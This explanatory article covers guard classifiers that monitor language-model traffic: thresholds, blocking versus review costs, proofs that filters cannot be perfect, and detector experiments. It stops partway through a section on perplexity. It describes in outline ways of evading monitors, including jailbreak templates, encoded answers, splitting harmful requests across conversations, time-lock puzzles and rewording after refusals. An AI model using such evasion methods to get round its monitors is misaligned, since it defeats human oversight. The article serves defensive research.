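# Guard classifiers for language model misuse: how they are trained, what they log and when they should block

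## What a guard classifier does, and what "hard filter" means

A guard classifier, or guard model, is a program that scores a language model's traffic for misuse, such as getting help with a weapon, malicious software or fraud. It takes in what a person asks the language model (the "assistant" in a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and in many systems also what the assistant answers, and returns a number for how likely the exchange is to be misuse. Other names for it are "guardrail model", "safety classifier" and "monitor". Many guards are smaller language models that developers have trained further on examples of harmful and harmless requests. Others, called activation probes, are smaller still and work on the internal numbers that the assistant already computes.

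Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and one reason to add a second model is that users can get around this training with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording or structuring a request so that a model gives help its developers trained it to refuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge that current training is not robust enough to stop such requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, using jailbreaks that were not in the guards' training data. The assistant refused 14% of attempts without guards and over 95% with them. Assistants have become harder to jailbreak since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model without guards has high refusal rates on jailbreaks designed to defeat its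 predecessors, but OpenAI still runs classifiers alongside it.

The other part is speed. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate classifier costs so little to retrain that they retrained theirs every week. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues generate training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, so they can respond to a new threat by editing the list and retraining. But fast retraining helps only if somebody notices the new threat, which depends on what the guard logs.

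### One request, from question to record

Suppose a student writing an essay on the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax asks an assistant how the attackers got in and how they took the data out without anyone noticing. The question is harmless, and public reports answer it, but people planning a break-in use the same vocabulary in their requests. Kramár and colleagues chose cybersecurity as their test domain partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble common defensive ones.

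**Input check.** The guard scores the request before the assistant answers. It may score more than the student typed. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If she attached a technical report containing fragments of attack code, the report counts towards the score.

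Her request should count as benign under Anthropic's policy, but it might still be blocked. Anthropic classes cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. Benign requests include education, high-level descriptions and questions about historical vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a precaution. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Something similar seems to have happened with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. SC Media, relaying reporting by The Register, describes users whose cybersecurity teaching material set off the guard. These are users' own accounts, and they don't show how often this happens.

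**Generation and output check.** If the score stays low, the assistant begins to write. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier of Sharma and colleagues produces a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output guards with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question, because an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own. If the answer to the student moved from history into working instructions, the score would rise partway through. Some products skip one of the two checks. An output check may force the system to hold text back until the guard has scored it, which users experience as delay (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*).

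**Action.** If a cybersecurity guard on Opus 5 does flag her, the system may use a fallback, passing the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers under its own label with a notice about the switch. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can reword the question or send it to the older model manually.

**Record.** Whatever the action, the system can store the exchange with its score, the threshold in force and what followed. Some checks only make sense at this stage. Anthropic's outline of its safeguards lists "more powerful offline classifiers" that search for jailbreaks, alongside real-time guards that block. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company also condenses interactions into summaries to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. An isolated odd question about Equifax would look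 very different there from the fiftieth in a series.

### Detection is one choice, the response another

Designers of a guard classifier decide how it detects misuse and what happens when it does. People who discuss "filters" tend to treat these two decisions as one.

Detection can rest on a fixed rule or on a learned score. Anthropic compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and a match is a match. OpenAI (2025) uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation for the same kind of material, and runs a learned classifier next to them, since a list cannot contain an image that nobody has reported yet. A learned guard gives a score *s*(*x*) for a request *x*, and the system compares it with a threshold *τ*:

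flag(*x*) = 1 if *s*(*x*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

Kramár and colleagues define their detector in essentially this form. They say the system can run a "misuse mitigation" above the threshold, but the formula doesn't specify which one.

Systems respond to a flag in many ways. The mildest is to allow the exchange and log it. In the two-stage cascade of Cunningham and colleagues, a flag from a first classifier that uses little compute only triggers a check by a more accurate one. In one version, the first classifier flagged about 10% of all traffic, which was acceptable for choosing what to check again, though refusing every flagged exchange would have made the product unusable. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and releases it if the checks pass. Anthropic can add instructions to the assistant's prompt to steer the reply. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse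 a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so a flag can affect how the assistant responds to a user's later requests.

Fallback, refusal and measures against accounts come next. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email from OpenAI, and loses access if it continues past a set period, usually seven days. The response can vary by subject within one product. On Opus 5, a cybersecurity flag can lead to a fallback, while a flag for trying to extract the model's internal reasoning leads to a block.

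A hard filter is a rule or threshold that automatically stops a request or an answer, with no further judgement. The term describes what the system does when it detects something, however it detects it. A keyword rule that only adds a line to a log is therefore not a hard filter. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues is one, although it is a trained model, because the system stops the answer once the score at any token passes the threshold, and nothing that would have come later can reverse the decision. Any learned guard becomes a hard filter if passing its threshold triggers an automatic block.

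The classifier and the software around it can fail separately, as happened during Anthropic's testing. Sharma and colleagues had offered outsiders a reward for breaking the system, and one report at first looked like a complete success. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but a fault in the surrounding software then let up to 128 more tokens through, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

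### Exploit and payload

What a guard detects depends on what its makers labelled as misuse, and here "jailbreak" and "harmful request" come apart. Piet and colleagues split a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording designed to get round the refusal, and a payload, the harmful request that it carries. Many exploits are reusable templates with a blank for the payload. Either part can occur without the other, which gives four cases:

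| Exploit | Payload | Example | Label "jailbreak attempt" | Label "harmful content" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | The student's question about Equifax | no | no |
| yes | no | A jailbreak template copied from a forum, with a request for a pancake recipe | yes | no |
| no | yes | A plain request for software to break into a company's network | no | yes |
| yes | yes | The same template, with the request for break-in software | yes | yes |

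The two labels agree in the top and bottom rows and disagree in the middle. A classifier trained on "jailbreak attempt" learns features of wording and structure, whatever the topic, while one trained on "harmful content" learns topic and purpose and should pass the pancake recipe. Which label is better depends on what the system does with a flagged prompt. Blocking the recipe prevents no harm, but logging it could be useful, because someone may be testing a template before using it for a harmful request.

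This causes problems in published comparisons. Artificial Analysis tested several guards that accept a written policy, and wrote a policy for each. The policy for IBM's Granite Guardian includes jailbreak attempts among the things to block. The policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lists only kinds of harm and classifies everything else as safe. Taken literally, these policies require Granite Guardian to block the jailbreak prompt asking for a pancake recipe and gpt-oss-safeguard to allow it. Test data can keep the two labels separate. ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot, has one human label for toxicity and another for jailbreaking.

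Piet and colleagues wanted to catch jailbreaks specifically. They object to detectors that judge only the answer, because those also flag toxic exchanges in which nobody used a jailbreak. They added harmful requests to the jailbreaks in their dataset that lacked one, so their error rates mostly measure how well the detector handles the two together, and are little guide to how it handles jailbreak templates around harmless requests. They also let their detector label a failed jailbreak either benign or malicious, which is reasonable for blocking but less so for recording attempts.

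### Thresholds and the ways to be wrong

Once the labels are settled, every exchange falls into one of four cells:

| | Guard flags it | Guard does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| **Harmless** | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless exchanges that the guard flags. Some benchmarks report specificity, which is one minus this rate.
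- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of misuse that it misses. Recall is one minus this rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged exchanges that really are misuse.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all exchanges, the share of traffic that is misuse.

If the guard flags the student's question, that is a false positive, even where Anthropic deliberately blocks such questions as a safety margin.

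Raising the threshold can lower the false positive rate, but it can also raise the false negative rate. Developers commonly choose a false positive rate they can tolerate and accept the resulting misses. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set thresholds so that a guard would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The number of additional misses at a stricter threshold varies between guards. When Piet and colleagues reduced the false positive rate of their weekly retrained detector from 1% to 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 0.3%, or one more per thousand. These results assume that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

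Unlike the two error rates, precision combines counts from different rows of the table, so it changes with the base rate even when the guard stays the same. About 7% of the prompts in the ToxicChat test set are toxic. Where misuse is much rarer than that, the same guard at the same threshold has lower precision, and most of its flags may be false.

Companies also often publish the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the guard flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow deployment, on live traffic but without acting on its verdicts, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates differ because the flag rate also includes any misuse the guard caught. When misuse is rare, the difference is small, and the flag rate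 is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate. The flag rate does not measure misses, which are unlabelled among the other 99.95% of exchanges.

### Where the evidence comes from

We can calculate whether an automatic block is worth having from error rates, a base rate and the harm done by each kind of mistake. The result depends on the accuracy of those numbers, and most of them come from experiments on fixed datasets. Artificial Analysis ran the same 7,232 prompts through every guard in its comparison, which makes the comparison fair, but stored prompts don't change in response to a guard. Dated prompts allow a harder test. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, so they could train a detector on the first month and test it on the rest.

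In human red-teaming, people try to break a system on its developer's behalf, adapting their attacks as they go. Cunningham and colleagues report over 1,700 hours of red-teaming for their final system. Because all the participants are there to attack, their results provide little evidence of how often students get blocked. Data from deployed systems includes students and attackers in their true proportions, but most of it is unlabeled, and most of the published figures come from the companies that run the guards.

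## Theory: base rates, costs and the choice between blocking and recording

Suppose an assistant handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are misuse, and its guard has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. These figures are hypothetical, though Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic. The guard flags 95 cases of misuse and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 595, or 16%, and about five in six flagged exchanges are harmless.

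### Why most flags can be false

This surprises many people, because 95% and 0.05% sound like the figures of a very accurate guard. They are committing the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a test by its error rates and forgetting how rare its target is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His hypothetical installation produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

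Bayes' theorem, written in odds, shows why:

odds of misuse after a flag = odds of misuse before × (recall / false positive rate).

In the guard example, the odds of misuse before a flag are 1 to 9,999, and a flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900. The new odds are 0.19, or a probability of 16%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 16.7%, because recall is already 95%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise precision to 66%.

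The base rate has just as much influence, and the developer doesn't control it. Here is the same guard on four kinds of traffic:

| Misuse per million exchanges | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 70,000 (about the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat) | 99% |

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that F1, a common benchmark score that combines precision and recall, is a poor measure of how a classifier behaves in deployment, because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same problem with a detector of malicious computer commands. When the researchers ran the detector to look for false positives, they found far more than they had expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate.

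### Choosing between allowing, recording and blocking

A guard with low precision may still be right to block. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

The same reasoning works for a guard with three possible actions. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is misuse, given its score. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false block and *r* the cost of one review. Reviewers see the exchange after the assistant has answered, so they can't prevent all the harm. Let *d* be the share that later action, such as closing the account, can still prevent. The expected costs are:

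| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | *pM* |
| Record and review | *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*M* |
| Block | (1 − *p*)*F* |

Review beats allowing when *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*M* < *pM*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*M* from both sides leaves *r* < *pdM*, so the condition is

*p* > *r* / (*dM*).

Blocking beats review when (1 − *p*)*F* < *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*M*. Moving everything with *p* to one side gives

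*p* > (*F* − *r*) / (*F* + (1 − *d*)*M*).

Suppose that a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, and that ten reviews cost as much as one false block, so *M* = 100, *F* = 1 and *r* = 0.1. If later action can prevent 90% of the harm, review pays above about 0.11% and blocking above about 8.2%. If it can prevent none, review is money wasted and the choice is between allowing and blocking. Blocking then pays when *p* exceeds *F*/(*M* + *F*), which is about 1%. Other values of *d* give these thresholds:

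| Share of harm that later action can prevent (*d*) | Review pays above | Blocking pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 8.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.10% | 45% |

Suppose the student's question about the Equifax breach gets a 3% probability of misuse. If the feared harm is a fraud that takes weeks of further messages to carry out, staff have time to intervene, so *d* is high and the system should answer her and record the exchange. If the feared harm is that someone learns a dangerous method, nobody can take the answer back, so *d* is close to zero and the system should block her question, even though there is a 97% chance that she is harmless. With these costs, review is never the lowest-cost action when *d* is below about 0.1.

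The rule also applies to the 595 flags from the opening example. The total cost is 9,500 units if all are allowed (95 misses at 100 each), about 1,010 if all are reviewed at *d* = 0.9, and 500 if all are blocked. Blocking is therefore the single policy with the lowest cost, even though 84% of the blocks fall on harmless exchanges. Review has a lower cost only if later action can prevent more than about 95% of the harm. A system that used the individual scores could do better than any single policy, because some of those flags will have a probability of misuse well under 16% and should be reviewed instead.

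Rules with two thresholds are older than guard classifiers. Zhou, Yao and Luo (2010) proposed one for spam, in which a filter accepts an email, rejects it or leaves it undecided until more information is available. They compute both thresholds from the costs of each action. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) reports that social platforms also moderate content this way, sending reviewers the posts that fall between two thresholds.

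*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a closely related rule for sending automatic decisions to a human. It sets costs of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a decision to let a case pass should go to review when its probability of error exceeds 1%, and a decision to act on a case should go to review when that probability exceeds 33%. The formulas above give the same thresholds if *d* = 1, meaning the review comes in time to prevent all the harm. The value of *d* matters so much for guards because a chat user expects an answer within seconds, whereas an undecided email can wait for its review.

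#### Stakes and review capacity

A single pair of thresholds is too crude if *M* varies between requests. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. By the same logic, a guard needs a lower blocking threshold for weapons than for spam. Developers can also give different kinds of error different weights earlier, when they compare detectors, as Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind do.

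Staff time may override the calculation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that review capacity, not a precision target, sets the false positive rate in practice. This can reduce recall a lot. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, refitted one detection pipeline to several review budgets. The pipeline caught 26% of fraud at a budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%.

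A team with a limited budget should review the cases where review reduces expected cost the most, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves for its own rule. With the costs used here and *d* = 0.9, those are the exchanges with a probability near 1%, where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost. Exchanges with the highest scores are a poor use of reviewers' time, since the system can block them without review. However, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, a borderline case whose true cost is fairly predictable may deserve review less than a less predictable case further from the border.

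### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs *p* to be calibrated, meaning that about 3% of all exchanges given a probability of 3% are misuse. A guard's raw score is rarely calibrated. Suppose developers train a guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a request a score of 95%. If one exchange in 10,000 is misuse, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate lowers that probability to 0.19%, which is barely enough for a review at *d* = 0.9. The raw score would have to be about 99.9% to reach the 8.2% needed for a block.

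The correction assumes that misuse in deployment differs from misuse in the training data only in frequency, but attackers have every reason to make their misuse look different. It also requires the true base rate, which developers can only estimate. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that existing guards tend to be overconfident and that their calibration is much worse under attack. When a classifier ranks cases well but reports extreme probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment, which is probably the realistic approach for guards too.

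Such an experiment takes a lot of data when the rates are this low. *Agentic Commerce Bench* reports no false alarms on 80 harmless samples and concludes only that the true rate is probably below 3.8%. By the same arithmetic, developers would need about 6,000 harmless samples without a false alarm to conclude that the rate is probably below 0.05%. There may also be no threshold that gives the desired rate. In the same benchmark, many harmless sessions shared the highest possible score, so two of the three systems exceeded their 1% limit on false alarms, and any higher threshold would have blocked nothing.

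At the bottom of the review band, one exchange in 900 is misuse. By the formula, a review is only just worthwhile there, but people may not read the 900th exchange as carefully as the first. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. He knew of no such experiments in computer security. If tired reviewers miss a fifth of the misuse they review, *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the blocking threshold from 8.2% to 3.1%. One argument for a cascade is that a second classifier doesn't get tired.

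The table of costs assumes that a blocked attacker doesn't try again. But an attacker who sees a refusal learns that the wording failed, and learns nothing if the request is only recorded silently. Axelsson expected the more skilled intruders to vary their methods once detection products were on sale, since vendors couldn't keep the signatures secret.

The effect on the rule can be large. If one in ten blocked attackers rewords the request and gets through unnoticed, blocking leaves a tenth of the harm in place, as review does at *d* = 0.9, and becomes the better choice only when *p* exceeds 90%. This is an extreme case, because systems can also record blocks, and someone who keeps rewording a blocked request leaves an obvious trail.

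The rule treats the number of attempts as fixed, but a refusal may deter a casual user, and so may knowing that staff investigate suspicious accounts. Deterrence would make either action more valuable than its effect on a single exchange suggests, but the theory can't show which deters more.

If *r* covers only staff time, it omits the privacy that the other 899 people in that group of 900 lose when someone reads their conversation. Including this loss raises *r* and the probability needed to justify review. At *d* = 0.9, review is never the lowest-cost action once *r* exceeds about 0.89 times the cost of a false block. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even cost for a different method of choosing cases for review. A high enough privacy cost therefore leads the rule to block more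 people, so privacy is not a simple argument for recording less.

The rule judges each exchange alone, without considering the user's history. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem. Acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative.

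The opening example shows why waiting for more evidence is appealing. After one flag, the probability of misuse is 16%. A second flag from the same person raises it to over 99%, assuming that false alarms are independent and that the person is misusing the assistant either both times or neither time. Independence is doubtful, because a security lecturer whose teaching material triggers the guard on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday.

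### Theoretical limits of filtering

Training can lower the error rates in these formulas, but several proofs show that it can't bring them to zero for every kind of misuse.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins by applying Rice's theorem to the programs that assistants write. The theorem, from 1953, establishes that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No guard can therefore sort every possible output correctly by what it would do when run. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but add that checking what real programs do is also hard, as decades of virus detection have shown.

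Their next argument also covers answers of limited length. An encoded answer has the same content as a plain one for anyone who can decode it. If the assistant can apply any encoding a user describes, and the guard can't determine which codes the user can read, then any text could be an encoded forbidden answer, so the guard has to permit everything or nothing. This proof applies to guards that check only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to systems that also use the request, which is one more reason to prefer an exchange classifier. They did not consider detectors that read a model's internal numbers.

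Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user can gather individually harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, and many would-be attackers don't. Scoring each piece more accurately doesn't help against those who do, because each piece is harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want developers to treat misuse as a computer security problem, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Under the decision rule, the system would allow every exchange because *p* is low for each one. Only a record that links the exchanges could reveal the plan.

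Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that use much less computation than the model they guard. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. An attacker could in principle quickly create a puzzle that contains a harmful request and disguise it as an ordinary prompt. The large model has enough computation to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs significantly faster can't detect that there is one.

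The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, and it shows only that *some* language model exists for which every such filter fails. Ball and colleagues construct that model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have foreshadowed real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that today's assistants behave like the constructed model. The proof also covers only filters that cannot access the model's internals while in use. An activation probe has that access, so the proof leaves open whether a probe could succeed.

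Checking the answer instead of the request avoids this obstacle. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies only when the harmfulness of an answer is itself hard to compute, as with a business plan whose damaging consequences nobody can foresee by reading it. They say an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text.

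*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the most general result. If a model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some algorithm can settle every case. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so a hard filter can enforce it perfectly, though the list may not capture what is harmful. The policy "no program that ever performs a harmful action" is undecidable, and every guard for it gets infinitely many outputs wrong. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for guardrails that check an AI agent's programs before they run, and shows that no finite blacklist can block all the dangerous programs.

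Monitoring the program as it runs is easier. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. This helps with agents that operate computers, but it can't stop a person who reads the answer from acting on it outside the system.

#### Why an imperfect filter can be worth having

A guard that makes infinitely many errors may still err rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that their theorem puts no lower limit on the average error. For any fixed pattern of use, a finite set of texts accounts for almost all use, so a guard could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through and would almost never block a permitted one. The proof shows only that such a guard exists. No general method can build it for an undecidable policy.

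Good average performance on ordinary use also gives little protection against attackers, who choose the unusual cases. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their success rate, times the smallest loss from a success. In the opening example, this bound is 0.0001 × 0.05 × 100, or 500 units per million exchanges. If attackers learned to succeed half the time, it would rise to 5,000, even though the false positive rate on ordinary users would not change.

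Even then the guard would be worth having. Without it, the total for 100 cases of misuse is 10,000 units. If it blocks everything it flags, the total falls to 1,000, made up of 500 for the five misses and 500 for the false blocks. If half the misuse gets through, the total is 5,500. With *M* = 100, blocking is better than having no guard as long as it stops more than 5 of the 100 cases. With *M* = 10 it has to stop more than 50, and with *M* = 5 it would only break even if it stopped all 100. The case for blocking therefore depends on how bad the misuse is and how well the guard holds up against people trying to evade it. A proof that some misuse will always get through doesn't measure either of these. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policies on what a text means or causes set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, rather than demand that a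 system never produce prohibited text.

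## Experiments on features taken from the text of a request

A guard classifier has to turn the text of a request into numbers before it can score it. Suppose a student types, "How did the attackers get into Equifax, and how did they take the data out without anyone noticing?" A blocklist records only whether the question contains a listed phrase. A word-count classifier turns the question into thousands of numbers, nearly all zero, and a model that rates tone might turn it into four. Each method discards some of the information in the question, which then can't affect the score.

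### Exact matches and blocklists

The simplest feature is whether a request contains something on a list. A fixed rule works well for the lists of known child sexual abuse images that Anthropic and OpenAI use. People have already examined every item, so the system only has to recognise it. The user's reasons hardly matter, because almost none would make the image acceptable.

Accidental matches are also extremely rare. If one harmless image in a billion matched by accident and one upload in a million were illegal, 99.9% of matches would still be correct. The lookup takes very little compute. It misses new material and copies that someone has altered enough to change the fingerprint.

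Lists of words have few of these advantages, because the same words appear in harmless requests. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a three-stage guard that begins with a list of text patterns typical of attacks. They measured performance with F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. F1 reaches 1 only if the guard makes no mistakes. Adding the patterns in front of a word-count classifier made the system about a third faster but lowered its F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. If the patterns can block requests but not approve them, as is usual for such a list, the whole drop in F1 comes from false alarms. The guard would then have flagged at least 470 of the 2,756 harmless test prompts, compared with 68 for the classifier alone. The patterns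 caught only 1 of 3,196 attacks from unfamiliar sources.

Pattern matching works better when the target has a fixed format. Majhi and colleagues found personal data easy enough to detect from surface text that they consider pattern matching sufficient.

### Word and character counts

A word-count classifier adds up evidence from many words, so no single word decides the score. The usual method is TF-IDF, which gives each word *w* in a request the weight

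(number of times *w* occurs in the request) × log(*N* / *N*<sub>w</sub>),

where *N* is the number of training prompts and *N*<sub>w</sub> the number that contain *w*. With 10,000 training prompts, a word found in 9,000 of them gets a weight of about 0.1 per occurrence, and a word found in ten gets 6.9. "The" therefore counts for almost nothing in the student's question, while "Equifax" counts for a lot.

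The largest version Majhi and colleagues tested used about 20,000 such numbers, for single words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters. They added eight simple measures, including length, the share of capital letters and how often words repeat. They fed these features to several classifiers that run on ordinary processors, including LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and a linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM). For comparison, they fine-tuned language models that need graphics processors, including Google's Gemma-2B and a much smaller model called Mamba-130M.

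The data came from nine public collections with 43,523 distinct prompts, 55% of them malicious. The "familiar" test mixed all nine collections and split them at random. The "unfamiliar" test used four collections to train the word-count classifiers and the other five to test them.

| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | 0.964 | 0.424 | $0.17 |
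| LightGBM on word counts | 0.968 | 0.412 | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | $6.80 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | $13.54 |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | – |

The costs are estimates, which multiply response times on the researchers' own machines by Amazon's list prices.

On familiar attacks, LightGBM scores within 0.006 of Gemma-2B at about a fifth of the cost. When both flag about 2.5% of harmless prompts, Gemma-2B catches 97.1% of attacks and LightGBM catches 95.9%. For an assistant with 100 cases of misuse per million exchanges, Gemma-2B would catch about one more case for an extra $10.77. That is very little money if the misuse is serious, so the fivefold price difference is a weaker reason to choose LightGBM than it seems.

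Detectors that rely on vocabulary, such as those using word counts, often flag harmless questions as attacks because they contain alarming words. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives two examples, a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. The student's question is another example.

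The evidence on disguised spelling is confusing. When Majhi and colleagues scrambled characters in the familiar prompts, LightGBM scored 0.948 and Gemma-2B only 0.687, but their appendices give LightGBM an F1 of about 0.35 on scrambled text. The most likely explanation is that the higher-scoring LightGBM classifier had trained on scrambled examples and the lower-scoring one had not. If so, classifiers that use word counts can handle a disguise their developers anticipated, but the results don't show that they are robust to disguises in general.

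### Why confident errors defeat escalation

LightGBM caught only 26% of attacks in the unfamiliar collections. A word that never occurred in training isn't one of the 20,000 features, so it adds nothing to the score. A request made up mostly of such words gets a low score, as a recipe does, because the classifier detects no sign of an attack. The score therefore doesn't distinguish requests with familiar, harmless wording from requests with unfamiliar wording.

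This undermines cascades. In the system of Majhi and colleagues, LightGBM decides alone unless its score is within 0.15 of 0.5, in which case Mamba-130M decides. If the cheap stage blocks a share *b* of the attacks and escalates a share *e*, then

recall of the cascade = *b* + *e* × (recall of the costly stage on the cases it receives).

Even a perfect second stage can't raise recall above *b* + *e*, because it never sees the attacks that the cheap stage confidently allowed.

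Without Mamba-130M, the system missed 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks. Escalating 20% of the prompts to Mamba-130M recovered 397 of them and left 1,910 undetected, so F1 rose only from 0.435 to 0.573. Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 misses, or 72% of the attacks, as confident errors. This is an overcount, because LightGBM must have classified the 397 recovered attacks with low confidence for them to be escalated. The correct share is at most 60%, which is still high enough to make the cascade ineffective against unfamiliar attacks.

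Escalating a wider range of scores helps, but it reduces the savings. When the researchers widened the range for a cascade with the SVM as its first stage, its result on scrambled text rose from 0.49 to 0.82, but it escalated 55% of prompts. They also trained a small model to choose which prompts to escalate. On scrambled text, it escalated only 0.4% of them and did worse than the fixed rule, because it had learned not to escalate prompts with confident scores. They suggest using a signal that doesn't depend on confidence, such as the share of a request's word sequences that never appeared in training.

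The unfamiliar test overstates how well the compute-intensive models cope. It contains only 100 harmless prompts, so flagging every prompt scores 0.985, higher than any classifier in the table. Mamba-130M wrongly flagged about 42 of the 100. Gemma-2B's score rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when it was trained on data from all nine collections, but that data was a random 70% of the whole corpus and probably included many of the test prompts. Majhi and colleagues used a single trained version of Mamba-130M for all their tests. If that version was trained on the same mixture, its score of 0.981 is also weak evidence that it can detect new attacks.

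### Perplexity and embeddings

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a request of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it)).

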